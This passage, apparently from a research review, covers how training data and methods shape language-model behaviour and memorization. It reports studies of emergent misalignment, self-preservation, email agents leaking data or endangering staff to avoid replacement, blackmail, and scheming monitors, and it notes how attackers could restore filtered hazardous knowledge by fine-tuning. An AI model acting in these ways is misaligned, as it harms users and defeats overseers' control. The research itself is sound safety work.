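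For more complex behaviours, de la Fuente and Conmy compared whole responses with different amounts of reasoning. Models trained on more explicit reasons showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts and more self-preservation in 36 simulated conversations. In the weakest training sets, practical arguments replaced most of those reasons. In the self-preservation set, these arguments still favoured keeping the model running, so the comparison is between stronger and weaker reasons, not between reasons and no reasons. The self-preservation result also shows that explaining a behaviour can spread bad conduct as well as good.

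Varied data doesn't always improve generalization either. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that training safety monitors on more types of failure together clearly helped them detect some unfamiliar types, such as scheming, but made little difference for most.

### Emergent misalignment and training length

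The best-studied case of behaviour spreading beyond its training examples is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In a later experiment, a model trained on secure code said it would end a friendship after a betrayal, while a copy of the same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

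*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests that bad behaviour learned from examples in a single domain carries over to others because general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. In these experiments, models confined the bad behaviour to the training domain only when the researchers added a penalty for changing behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, they became generally misaligned. The general solution fitted the examples with a lower loss than the narrow one and was less affected by small disturbances.

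In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how the effect develops during training by fine-tuning 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, so that any general harm from fine-tuning would appear in both. Only two of the 12 were consistently misaligned across two random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

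In the runs that produced misalignment, it usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions became measurably worse. Across the seven affected runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint without a significant decline in alignment. Developers could have stopped five of those runs at that checkpoint and kept at least 90% of the task skill. However, smaller declines could have begun earlier without being statistically significant.

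By contrast, all 12 models trained on bad medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only about 39% of the task, and stopping training early could not prevent this while keeping 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest this is because medical advice is closer in meaning to the test questions, many of which are about safety and harm. In most of the medical runs where truthfulness declined more widely, stopping early could still prevent that decline.

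Each run lasted only one epoch, so the later steps in training the "overtrained" models used new examples of the same behaviour, not repeats. Misalignment can therefore grow with the amount of training even without repetition. The size of each adjustment to the model also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, misalignment fell by 76.5% and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

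Measurements after each epoch are more informative about repeated examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on several types of task after one, two and three passes over the same data. The average misalignment rate hardly changed after the first pass with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but it kept rising with another training method, which the paper calls OPD.

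| Training method | After one epoch | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.9% | 33.0% | 33.5% |
| OPD | 34.8% | 40.8% | 42.2% |

Extra passes can therefore add almost nothing or quite a lot, depending on how the model learns from the data. None of these runs used new examples in the second and third passes, so they can't show whether variety would have spread the behaviour further.

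Longer training can also defeat a safeguard that works at first. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that limits changes to internal features linked to misalignment. The method worked well for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returned over further epochs. The longer runs used a constant learning rate instead of one that fell to zero, which may have affected when misalignment returned.

### How far wider behaviour follows the training domain

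Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a relationship that helps explain when extra passes matter. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or excessively flattering answers in one domain and tested them in others. In each run, they recorded p_in, the share of responses in the training domain that showed the behaviour, and p_out, the share in another domain. The two followed approximately

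Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0 and 90% into about 1.28. The intercept α and the slope β depend on the pair of domains. The table uses invented values, with α = −0.8, to show what a change in slope does.

| Rate in the training domain | Rate elsewhere, β = 0.6 | Rate elsewhere, β = 0.35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
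| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 90% | 49% | 36% |
| 99% | 72% | 51% |

For a given pair of domains, runs with different numbers of epochs, dataset sizes and learning rates mostly fell along the same line. Longer training made the behaviour more common in the other domain largely by making it more common in the training domain. If this holds more widely, extra passes over the data should stop increasing the behaviour elsewhere once it stops increasing in the training domain. Replacing repeats with varied examples from the training domain might then have little separate effect, although Mukherjee and colleagues did not test this with the number of training steps fixed.

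The relationship is good enough for rough forecasts. For a model left out of the calculation, the line explained a median of 94% of the variation in flattering behaviour and 67% in unsafe behaviour. Changing which parts of the model were trained had a clearer effect on the slope. Training only the last three layers reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour once the model had learned it well in the training domain, but flattery spread almost equally either way.

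In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found that misalignment increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell in most of their runs. They then looked for an exception by training a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, but no run learned the advice equally well while behaving meaningfully better elsewhere.

This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models can learn almost all of a task before broad misalignment appears. The choice of domains probably explains part of the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues trained on one kind of advice and tested on others, which resembles the medical case where early stopping failed. Code is further from the questions that Schreiber and Goldstein asked. A curved relationship can also look like a sudden change, because the behaviour may stay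 too rare to detect in other domains until it is very common in the training domain.

### Format and the choice of examples

The content and number of examples don't fully determine how far a behaviour spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment when training examples were changed from requests for advice to coding tasks, or the reverse, while their content stayed the same. It also casts doubt on the idea that all narrow training leads to the same general misalignment. When researchers identified a pattern of internal activity in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model's behaviour got worse.

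*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that superficial properties of the data can change the result. At first, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a superficial difference between the datasets without changing their meaning, models repeatedly moved in and out of misalignment.

Individual examples also differ in their influence. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing a fifth of the bad examples lowered the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raised it by 10, depending on which ones were removed. The result of a comparison between a small repeated dataset and a large varied one could therefore depend on which examples are in the small set. To separate that from the effect of repetition, researchers would need to draw several small sets at random and train a model on each. They would also need to keep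 the format the same, because every extra pass repeats the format along with the content.

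## Changing the training data to make models better aligned

Most experiments on how behaviours spread use fine-tuning sets of a few thousand examples. Developers can also act earlier, in pretraining or midtraining, by changing how much of the data deals with a theme, such as AI systems that deceive people. How often a theme appears is separate from how often a passage is repeated, because a million training examples about deceptive AI could be a million different documents or ten documents repeated 100,000 times each.

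### Removing, adding and reweighting

A theme's frequency in training is the total number of times the model trains on passages about it. Developers can lower this number by removing passages, which brings it to zero if the filter catches them all, or raise it by adding new ones, which are usually machine-written. They can also reweight existing passages, for example by repeating a good source three times or sampling a bad one at half the usual rate. Repeating passages makes a theme more common but also makes those passages easier for the model to recite. Developers can avoid this side effect by adding new passages and training on each only once.

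Removing, adding and repeating training data are hard to do separately, because developers usually fix the number of training tokens in advance. If they remove a tenth of the data, they have to replace it with other text or with repeats of the remaining data.

Deduplication also reweights themes, usually by accident. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 documents about hostile robots and 10,000 about helpful ones. If the first group is 1,000 film summaries that each appear ten times and the second has no duplicates, deduplication changes the ratio from 1:1 to 1:10. There seems to be no published measurement of how much of the web's writing about AI is duplicated, so nobody knows which way deduplication shifts this theme in real corpora.

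### Alignment pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether training text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. If most such text describes AI that deceives people or seeks power, a model might predict the same behaviour for itself and therefore produce it. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion more, varying only the material about AI.

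The researchers measured the misalignment rate with 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the scenarios from articles and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The researchers generated training documents only for the first group, so the textbook scenarios show whether the effect extends to scenarios without such documents.

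| Training data | Misalignment rate, article questions | Misalignment rate, textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without documents about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% documents in which AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% documents in which AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing the theme. Doing both lowered the rate on article questions to 4%, but most of the advantage over adding examples alone disappeared after post-training. The filtered model also scored higher than the unfiltered one on a test of manipulative and callous personality traits. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave and answered closer to chance.

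On the main test too, a model that guesses between the two actions scores 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may reflect guessing more than a preference for the misaligned action. That model was also the most likely in the study to choose an option because of its position. Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, which pulls such a model's score towards 50%. The rise to 51% is therefore weak evidence that bad examples cause misalignment, but guessing can't explain the fall to 9%.

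### After post-training, and at different stages

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models identically, first on about 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They used several system prompts. With one that described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the misalignment rate on article questions was 34% for the unfiltered model, 28% for the filtered one and 9% for the one with added good examples.

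The misalignment rate of the model with added bad examples fell to 21%, below that of the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They also confined the synthetic documents to later stages of training and found that the effect depended on timing. The table gives misalignment rates on article questions, with the rates after post-training measured without a system prompt. Without synthetic documents, the rates were 44.7% before post-training and 34.9% after.

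| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Good examples: before, after post-training | Bad examples: before, after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2%, 13.2% | 50.8%, 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0%, 24.2% | 67.2%, 44.6% |
| An extra 1 billion tokens after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9%, 15.2% | 73.5%, 45.7% |

The late runs provide better evidence that bad examples do harm, because their results of 67% and 74% are well above chance. They also show that a developer can get most of the benefit of good examples without retraining a model from scratch. However, half of the extra stage's tokens were synthetic, compared with about 1% in the other runs, so its strong effect could come from concentration as well as lateness. The midtraining run is easier to interpret because it had the same 1% share as the run with documents throughout.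 It used a tenth as much synthetic text as that run but had a larger effect before post-training, and Tice and colleagues can't explain why.

Post-training was still necessary with good examples. The comparison may also overstate the examples' advantage, because the safety examples in post-training weren't aimed at this test. They mostly concerned harmful requests from users, not AI systems seeking power. The public Olmo 3 7B, which had different pretraining and more extensive post-training, scored 15.2% without a system prompt, close to the 13.2% scored by the best of these models trained on unfiltered text.

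The added text also had to resemble the tested situations. In a separate comparison, Tice and colleagues replaced the scenario documents in midtraining with stories about kind and dependable AI characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero an AI companion. The stories did much less to lower the misalignment rate, although the rewritten novels came to 881 million tokens. Much of a novel is plot and scenery, and few of the stories involved high-stakes choices like those in the test.

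None of this protected the models against emergent misalignment, as all four gave broadly misaligned answers after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The good examples also modestly reduced ability, with average scores on seven benchmarks falling from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Each condition had only one training run, and choosing between two written options is far simpler than acting as an agent with tools. Tice and colleagues say their results measure propensities, not the ability to carry out a misaligned plan.

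### Two kinds of repetition in the same study

*Alignment Pretraining* didn't set out to study repetition, but its token counts can be used to estimate how often the model saw each added document. Each article question had an average of 2,815 documents showing good behaviour, in forms such as news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries. All the synthetic documents, good and bad, came to about 11 billion tokens. The run with good examples throughout used 5.5 billion, so the model probably trained on each good document about once.

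The large fall in misalignment is therefore evidence about the effect of repeating a theme, not of repeating passages. The model met the same choice in the same kind of situation thousands of times, in different words each time. The study does not show what would happen if one document per scenario were repeated 2,815 times. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments with implanted facts, 20 passes over 2,000 varied documents were enough to implant plausible claims, but thousands of passes over one document per scenario would be much more extreme. Fewer documents might also have been enough, since misalignment rates usually settled early in midtraining.

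The second inference concerns the filtered corpus. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, leaving 453.5 billion tokens, and Tice and colleagues refilled the corpus to 500 billion by drawing retained documents at random. The average number of extra copies per document was

(500 − 453.5) / 453.5 ≈ 0.10

If the draws were independent, about 90% of the documents appeared once, 9% twice and 0.5% more often. By this estimate, the filtered model's training data differed from the unfiltered model's in the amount of repeated text as well as in its lack of AI text.

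Repetition on this scale is unlikely to explain the drop from 45% to 31%. Chai and Xiong's formula gives an extra loss of about 0.00002 bits per byte, although they fitted it to smaller models and whole epochs. The repeat counts are also far below those that did the most damage in Hernandez and colleagues' experiments. The filtered model's average benchmark score was only one point lower than the unfiltered model's.

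A bigger reason to doubt the filtered result is that the filter, which matched keywords and favoured catching everything over precision, also deleted articles on science, software, biology and military matters. Training a model on a corpus with a random 9.3% deleted and refilled in the same way would show how much of the drop came from losing the theme. This doubt doesn't apply to the result for added good examples, because that model's web text was unfiltered.

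### Training on the reasons before the examples

Added documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a developer's description of how a model should behave. They did this after pretraining and before fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

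A small experiment shows why the order of training might matter. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on identical conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese examples fitted both explanations, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy applied to other topics.

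They then applied the method to a safety problem. In the test scenarios, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by, for example, leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only simple conversations with one request and one answer.

| Alignment training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3-32B |
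| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

With 41 million tokens of spec documents, Li and colleagues needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to get the same result, depending on the model and on whether the examples included written reasoning. The advantage can disappear when fine-tuning data is plentiful. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about equally well with or without the spec documents, though misalignment was so close to zero in both versions that the test couldn't distinguish them.

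The content of the documents mattered even when their amount stayed the same. Li and colleagues compared three specs that shared five rules. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions, and Qwen2.5-32B did so at a rate of 20%. Adding more detailed rules reduced this rate to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%.

The spec used in the main experiment covered the same problem as the test. It discussed self-preservation, the fear of termination and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The results therefore show that documents on a theme can change behaviour in unfamiliar situations involving that theme, but not that they make a model well behaved in general. Li and colleagues also didn't compare varied documents with repeated ones.

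De la Fuente and Conmy also found that the full procedure made the released models less accurate on graduate-level science questions, apparently because the models had trained on reasoning written by a different model. Mixing in ordinary answers written by the model itself during fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy and kept the misalignment rate low. When the researchers later trained the released models on harmless examples, the model without spec documents had lost 88% of its improvement in alignment at the worst point, compared with 39% for the model with them. They ran this test only once for each model.

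### Removing hazardous knowledge

Filtering pretraining data works better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 relevant documents. Their strong filter deleted every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. A weaker version ran the flagged midtraining documents through a small classifier and kept almost half of them.

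O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a benchmark of harmless biology questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. The filtered models scored at about chance when the prompt left out the answer options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, and the models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within several hundred steps. This resistance matters most for models with downloadable parameters, because anyone can fine-tune them.

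Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of the topic prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. Running 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is cheap, and the harder part for an attacker is probably collecting good training text. O'Brien and colleagues took their biology text from a larger collection of datasets and tests, and they report that the whole collection cost more than $200,000 to make.

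O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats during midtraining, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering. In some cases it raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess. Slocum and colleagues had implanted false beliefs by using documents that consistently treated one claim as true. O'Brien and colleagues instead rewrote papers one at a time, and they suspect the result was too incoherent to establish a false belief.

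Deduplication leaves one copy of every passage, so a fact can survive in many passages that share no wording, whereas a topic filter aims to delete all of them. The *Deep Ignorance* filter could also catch near-duplicates that deduplication would miss, because it looked for terms instead of matching strings.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is suited to removing knowledge because precise facts occur in only a small part of the data, while tendencies such as toxicity don't depend on particular facts. They cite two studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output after safety training. The drop from 45% to 31% in *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that removing a theme can still affect a tendency, though by much less than adding good examples.

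Developers of larger models have used the same approach. Anthropic trained a classifier to find and remove potentially harmful information, such as details about chemical and biological weapons, from pretraining data, because it is difficult to remove from a finished model without harming other abilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering individual tokens becomes more effective as models grow. This is encouraging because O'Brien and colleagues tested only one fairly small model size.

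### Why deleting bad examples often fails

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) found that identifying and deleting the examples responsible for a fine-tuned model's bad behavior, then retraining, had surprisingly little effect. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, with answers either from a newer Gemini model or from the original Olmo 3 dataset. The Gemini answers led the model to commit blackmail in a test scenario and to doubt that the year was 2026, while the Olmo answers mostly did not.

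To find which prompts mattered, they then picked out the 734 of the 10,000 for which at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The results were the same for blackmail when they replaced the answers to 540 role-play prompts or deleted those prompts.

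The likely reason is that when an example is deleted, the model generalizes from the rest of the data, whereas a replacement answer shows it what to do instead. The remaining Gemini answers may contain milder versions of the behaviour, or suggest a kind of assistant that would behave that way. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, and they call their results preliminary. The results resemble those of *Alignment Pretraining*, where good examples of AI behaviour had a larger effect than the absence of bad ones.

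In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested deletion on a wider range of habits. They fine-tuned a midtrained Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and used several methods to score how much each example contributed to a given habit. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting the same number of examples at random. Deleting 10% of the data didn't reduce how often the model told users their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" near words such as "feeling". Removing all the bold formatting from the training answers didn't reduce the model's use of it.

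Many of these habits also appeared after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee think midtraining had already given the model an assistant persona with these habits, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations would bring out that persona. The main exception was refusing harmful requests, which did not increase after training on code. Deleting the examples that taught the model to refuse made refusals less common.

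The methods did work when the bad behaviour had a clear source. Training on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations produced emergent misalignment at a rate of 18.7%. Deleting a random half of the data reduced this to 13.9%. Deleting the half that a language model judged worst removed 97% of the financial examples and reduced the rate to zero.

Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* also traces a harmful behaviour to specific data, in this case from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It reports that leaving out the data sources most responsible for the behaviour reduced it by 84%. Deletion therefore seems to work when a behaviour depends on a limited part of the data, and to fail when the rest of the data or an earlier training stage also supports it. Even when deletion can work, a filter may have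 to be almost perfect, because work cited by Tice and colleagues suggests that when attackers plant harmful documents, the number planted can matter more than their share of the data.

### Good examples that cause bad behaviour elsewhere

A filter can also fail when no individual example is bad. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 examples, each appropriate in its own setting. One set contained advice to choose animals for breeding by sex, and another contained advice to researchers to keep and share their data. They then asked the models about similar decisions in settings where the same advice would be wrong, such as hiring people or handling mobile app users' data.

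| Test subject | Misalignment rate before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender equality | 0.6% to 3.4% | 29.2% to 51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2% to 2.4% | 11.9% to 31.2% |

The ranges cover the four models. On a standard test for emergent misalignment, the same models scored 2% or less, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The models' internal representations of the training and test questions were similar, and fine-tuning shifted them in similar directions. When Bakman and colleagues made the representations less similar during training, misalignment fell in most cases.

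Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the privacy training set didn't reliably help, but adding 50 good examples about users' private data returned the misalignment rate to its level before fine-tuning. Unlike the general examples, these showed the model where the learned behaviour should stop. It is hard for a developer to know in advance which settings need such examples.

Bakman and colleagues built their datasets to produce this effect, using training and test questions of similar structure, so the rates don't show how common it is in practice. They also found a weaker version in Dolly, an existing public dataset. Models fine-tuned on 391 harmless questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid to prevent a flat tyre, were more likely to discriminate between groups of job applicants than models fine-tuned on 391 random questions.

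### What deduplication would undo

A developer who changes training data to improve alignment may also deduplicate it, and the two can conflict. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly, but the effects follow from how each method works.

| Change to the data | Effect of deduplication afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Deleting documents on a theme | Leaves the change intact |
| Refilling the gap with repeated documents | Removes the repeats and shrinks the corpus |
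| Adding differently worded documents | Word matching leaves most of them; matching by meaning could remove many |
| Adding extra copies of chosen documents | Removes the extra copies |
| Replacing bad answers with good ones | Leaves the change intact if the new answers differ from one another |

*Alignment Pretraining* filtered documents about AI out of a corpus, then refilled it with repeated text. Deduplicating the corpus after the refill would have shrunk it back towards 453.5 billion tokens, but the documents about AI would still have been missing. Exact deduplication would, however, remove extra copies of a developer's principles. Developers can avoid this by repeating text only after deduplication, as Olmo 3's developers did, or by setting the number of repeats in the training software instead of storing copies in the dataset.

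Deduplication is less likely to remove varied synthetic documents, but it can still remove parts of them. Two news stories about the same AI decision would seldom share enough five-word strings for MinHash to match them. However, machine-written documents often reuse stock openings and conclusions, and removing repeated 50-token strings would cut these out. If the model's reasons for acting well appeared in a repeated passage, most of the documents would lose them.

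Semantic deduplication, which removes documents with similar meanings, is the greatest risk to this kind of data. *Alignment Pretraining* has thousands of documents for each scenario, which differ in form but describe similar situations with the same outcome. At the extreme, a filter that kept one document per scenario would reduce 5.5 billion tokens to about 2 million. A real filter would probably remove far fewer documents, because a research paper and a film summary have quite different embeddings. Developers could avoid the risk by adding these documents after deduplication or exempting them from it.

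## Fixes applied after the training data are chosen

Developers can also reduce leakage and misbehaviour without changing the training data. They can alter the training objective so that the model learns less from each copy, adjust the parameters (weights) of a finished model, or screen its output. Methods applied later usually require fewer resources, but they leave more memorized content in the model.

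### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Ordinary training adjusts the model to predict every token in a passage. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) proposes leaving some tokens out of the loss. The model still uses those tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them there. To reproduce the passage, it has to predict them from general language patterns it has learned.

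Suppose the model gives each memorized token a probability p and each skipped token a probability q, and that training skips one token in m. The chance of reproducing n tokens without an error is then

pⁿ⁽¹⁻¹ᐟᵐ⁾ × qⁿᐟᵐ

The table uses invented values, p = 0.999 and q = 0.5.

| Length of passage | No tokens skipped | 2% skipped | A third skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tokens | 95% | 48% | 1 in 108,000 |
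| 500 tokens | 61% | 1 in 1,700 | practically never |

Skipping 2% of tokens makes long recitations unlikely but does much less to prevent short ones. If the skipped tokens fall at random, about 82% of ten-token strings contain none of them, so the method offers little protection for something like a phone number.

Training must skip the same tokens in every copy of a duplicated passage. If the software chose a new 2% of tokens to skip in each of 128 copies, the model would still train on each token about 125 times. Instead, the software uses a hash of the tokens just before each token to decide whether to skip it, so it skips the same tokens in identical copies. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained this way, using a hash of the preceding 50 tokens and skipping 2% of tokens.

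Near-duplicates weaken this protection. Changing a single word alters the hash for the next 50 tokens, so training skips different tokens there than in the other copies, and the model can learn from the altered copy what was skipped in the others. Basing the hash on fewer tokens limits the problem, but the model then never trains on the word that follows certain common phrases.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on exact copies of book excerpts and measured the share of the original text that the output reproduced in order. After 128 exposures, their 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most excerpts with ordinary training and below 0.4 on all of them when training skipped 2% of tokens. General benchmark scores were about the same or slightly better. Skipping so few tokens may be enough because a model that guesses one token wrong often continues with different text. Someone who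 corrected the model after each error might recover much more.

Skipping tokens during training can't remove what a model has already memorized. *Democratizing AI* (2025) further trained existing models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on Wikipedia pages, skipping half the tokens. Exact recitation fell to about the level for pages left out of this training. For the larger model, it still rose slightly as training went on, probably because that model had memorized the skipped tokens in its original pretraining.

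### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one unit of data can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ in a single unit, such as one document. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

With a small ε, adding or removing the unit hardly changes which models the procedure is likely to produce. The term δ allows a very small chance that this limit fails. To meet the guarantee, the training software caps how much each example can influence an adjustment to the model, then adds random noise. The guarantee holds whatever someone later does with the model, including further training on other data.

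The guarantee weakens quickly when a passage has several copies. Suppose D contains k copies, each in a separate unit, and remove them one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k, which contains none. Leaving out δ for simplicity, the definition applies at every step:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^2ε × P(M(D₂) ∈ S) ≤ … ≤ e^kε × P(M(D_k) ∈ S)

For the passage as a whole, ε grows to kε, and the allowance δ grows to δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

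*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows what this guarantee implies for membership inference when a test wrongly flags 0.1% of texts that were not in the training data.

| Copies | ε for the passage | e^ε | Highest possible detection rate |
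| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 40% |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | no useful limit |

By 13 copies, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the bound no longer limits anything. These worst-case limits follow from the definition. A closer analysis of the algorithm might give tighter ones, and the leakage measured in real tests is usually far below them.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues state that repeated sequences count as separate units, so the guarantee does not cover the added exposure from extra copies. They sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The stated ε does account for repeated passes over the dataset. The batch size and number of steps imply roughly four passes, or about 53 trillion tokens of training on a dataset of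 13 trillion.

Hartmann and colleagues note that a developer could protect several records as one unit. But the developer would then have to work out how many documents contain the same information, possibly in different words, and add more noise.

In practice, VaultGemma memorized less than the bound for repeated text would allow. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and none of its continuations matched the next 50 tokens, even when they allowed differences of up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized some text. Sinha and colleagues didn't report results by the number of copies in the training data.

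VaultGemma's training method made it much less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 11.2% of questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019. On a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, it scored 39.1%, compared with 61.0% for Gemma 3 and 47.9% for GPT-2. Gemma 3's newer design and training methods probably explain some of its lead over VaultGemma.

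*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of longer answers. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2% and Gemma 3 1B averaged 51.9%. On science topics, the averages were 39.5% and 50.4%. A loss of factual knowledge is expected, because the noise that hides one person's phone number also hides a useful fact that appears in only one document.

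Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less compute than also applying it during pretraining, but it protects only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, since the model may have memorized sensitive text during pretraining.

### Unlearning and preference training

Unlearning trains a finished model to stop producing chosen text. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the actual next token in that text less probable. Negative preference optimization, a more stable version, treats the text as an answer to avoid. In principle, one example of a passage is enough to unlearn it, however many copies the model trained on, but the developer has to know which passages to target.

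Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, developed a method that aims to discourage recitation in general. They prompted a model with the openings of a million web documents and selected the 16,000 passages it reproduced most closely. Another model paraphrased each one. They then trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase y to the original x by minimizing

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)])

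Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the model before this training, β is a scaling factor, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the paraphrase becomes more probable and the original less probable.

The table compares these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The book and web columns give the percentage of prompts for which the output shared more than half of the real continuation. The creative writing column gives the percentage of 11-word strings in the model's stories, poems and speeches that also occur in The Pile.

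| Method | Books | Web | Creative writing | Knowledge test | Recall of requested texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.6 | 33.4 | 17.3 | 64.0 | 26.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.4 | 28.2 | 16.9 | 63.9 | 17.0 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.0 | 28.3 | 17.7 | 64.0 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 11.8 | 31.9 | 17.8 | 63.9 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO | 1.6 | 21.6 | 12.9 | 61.2 | 1.5 |

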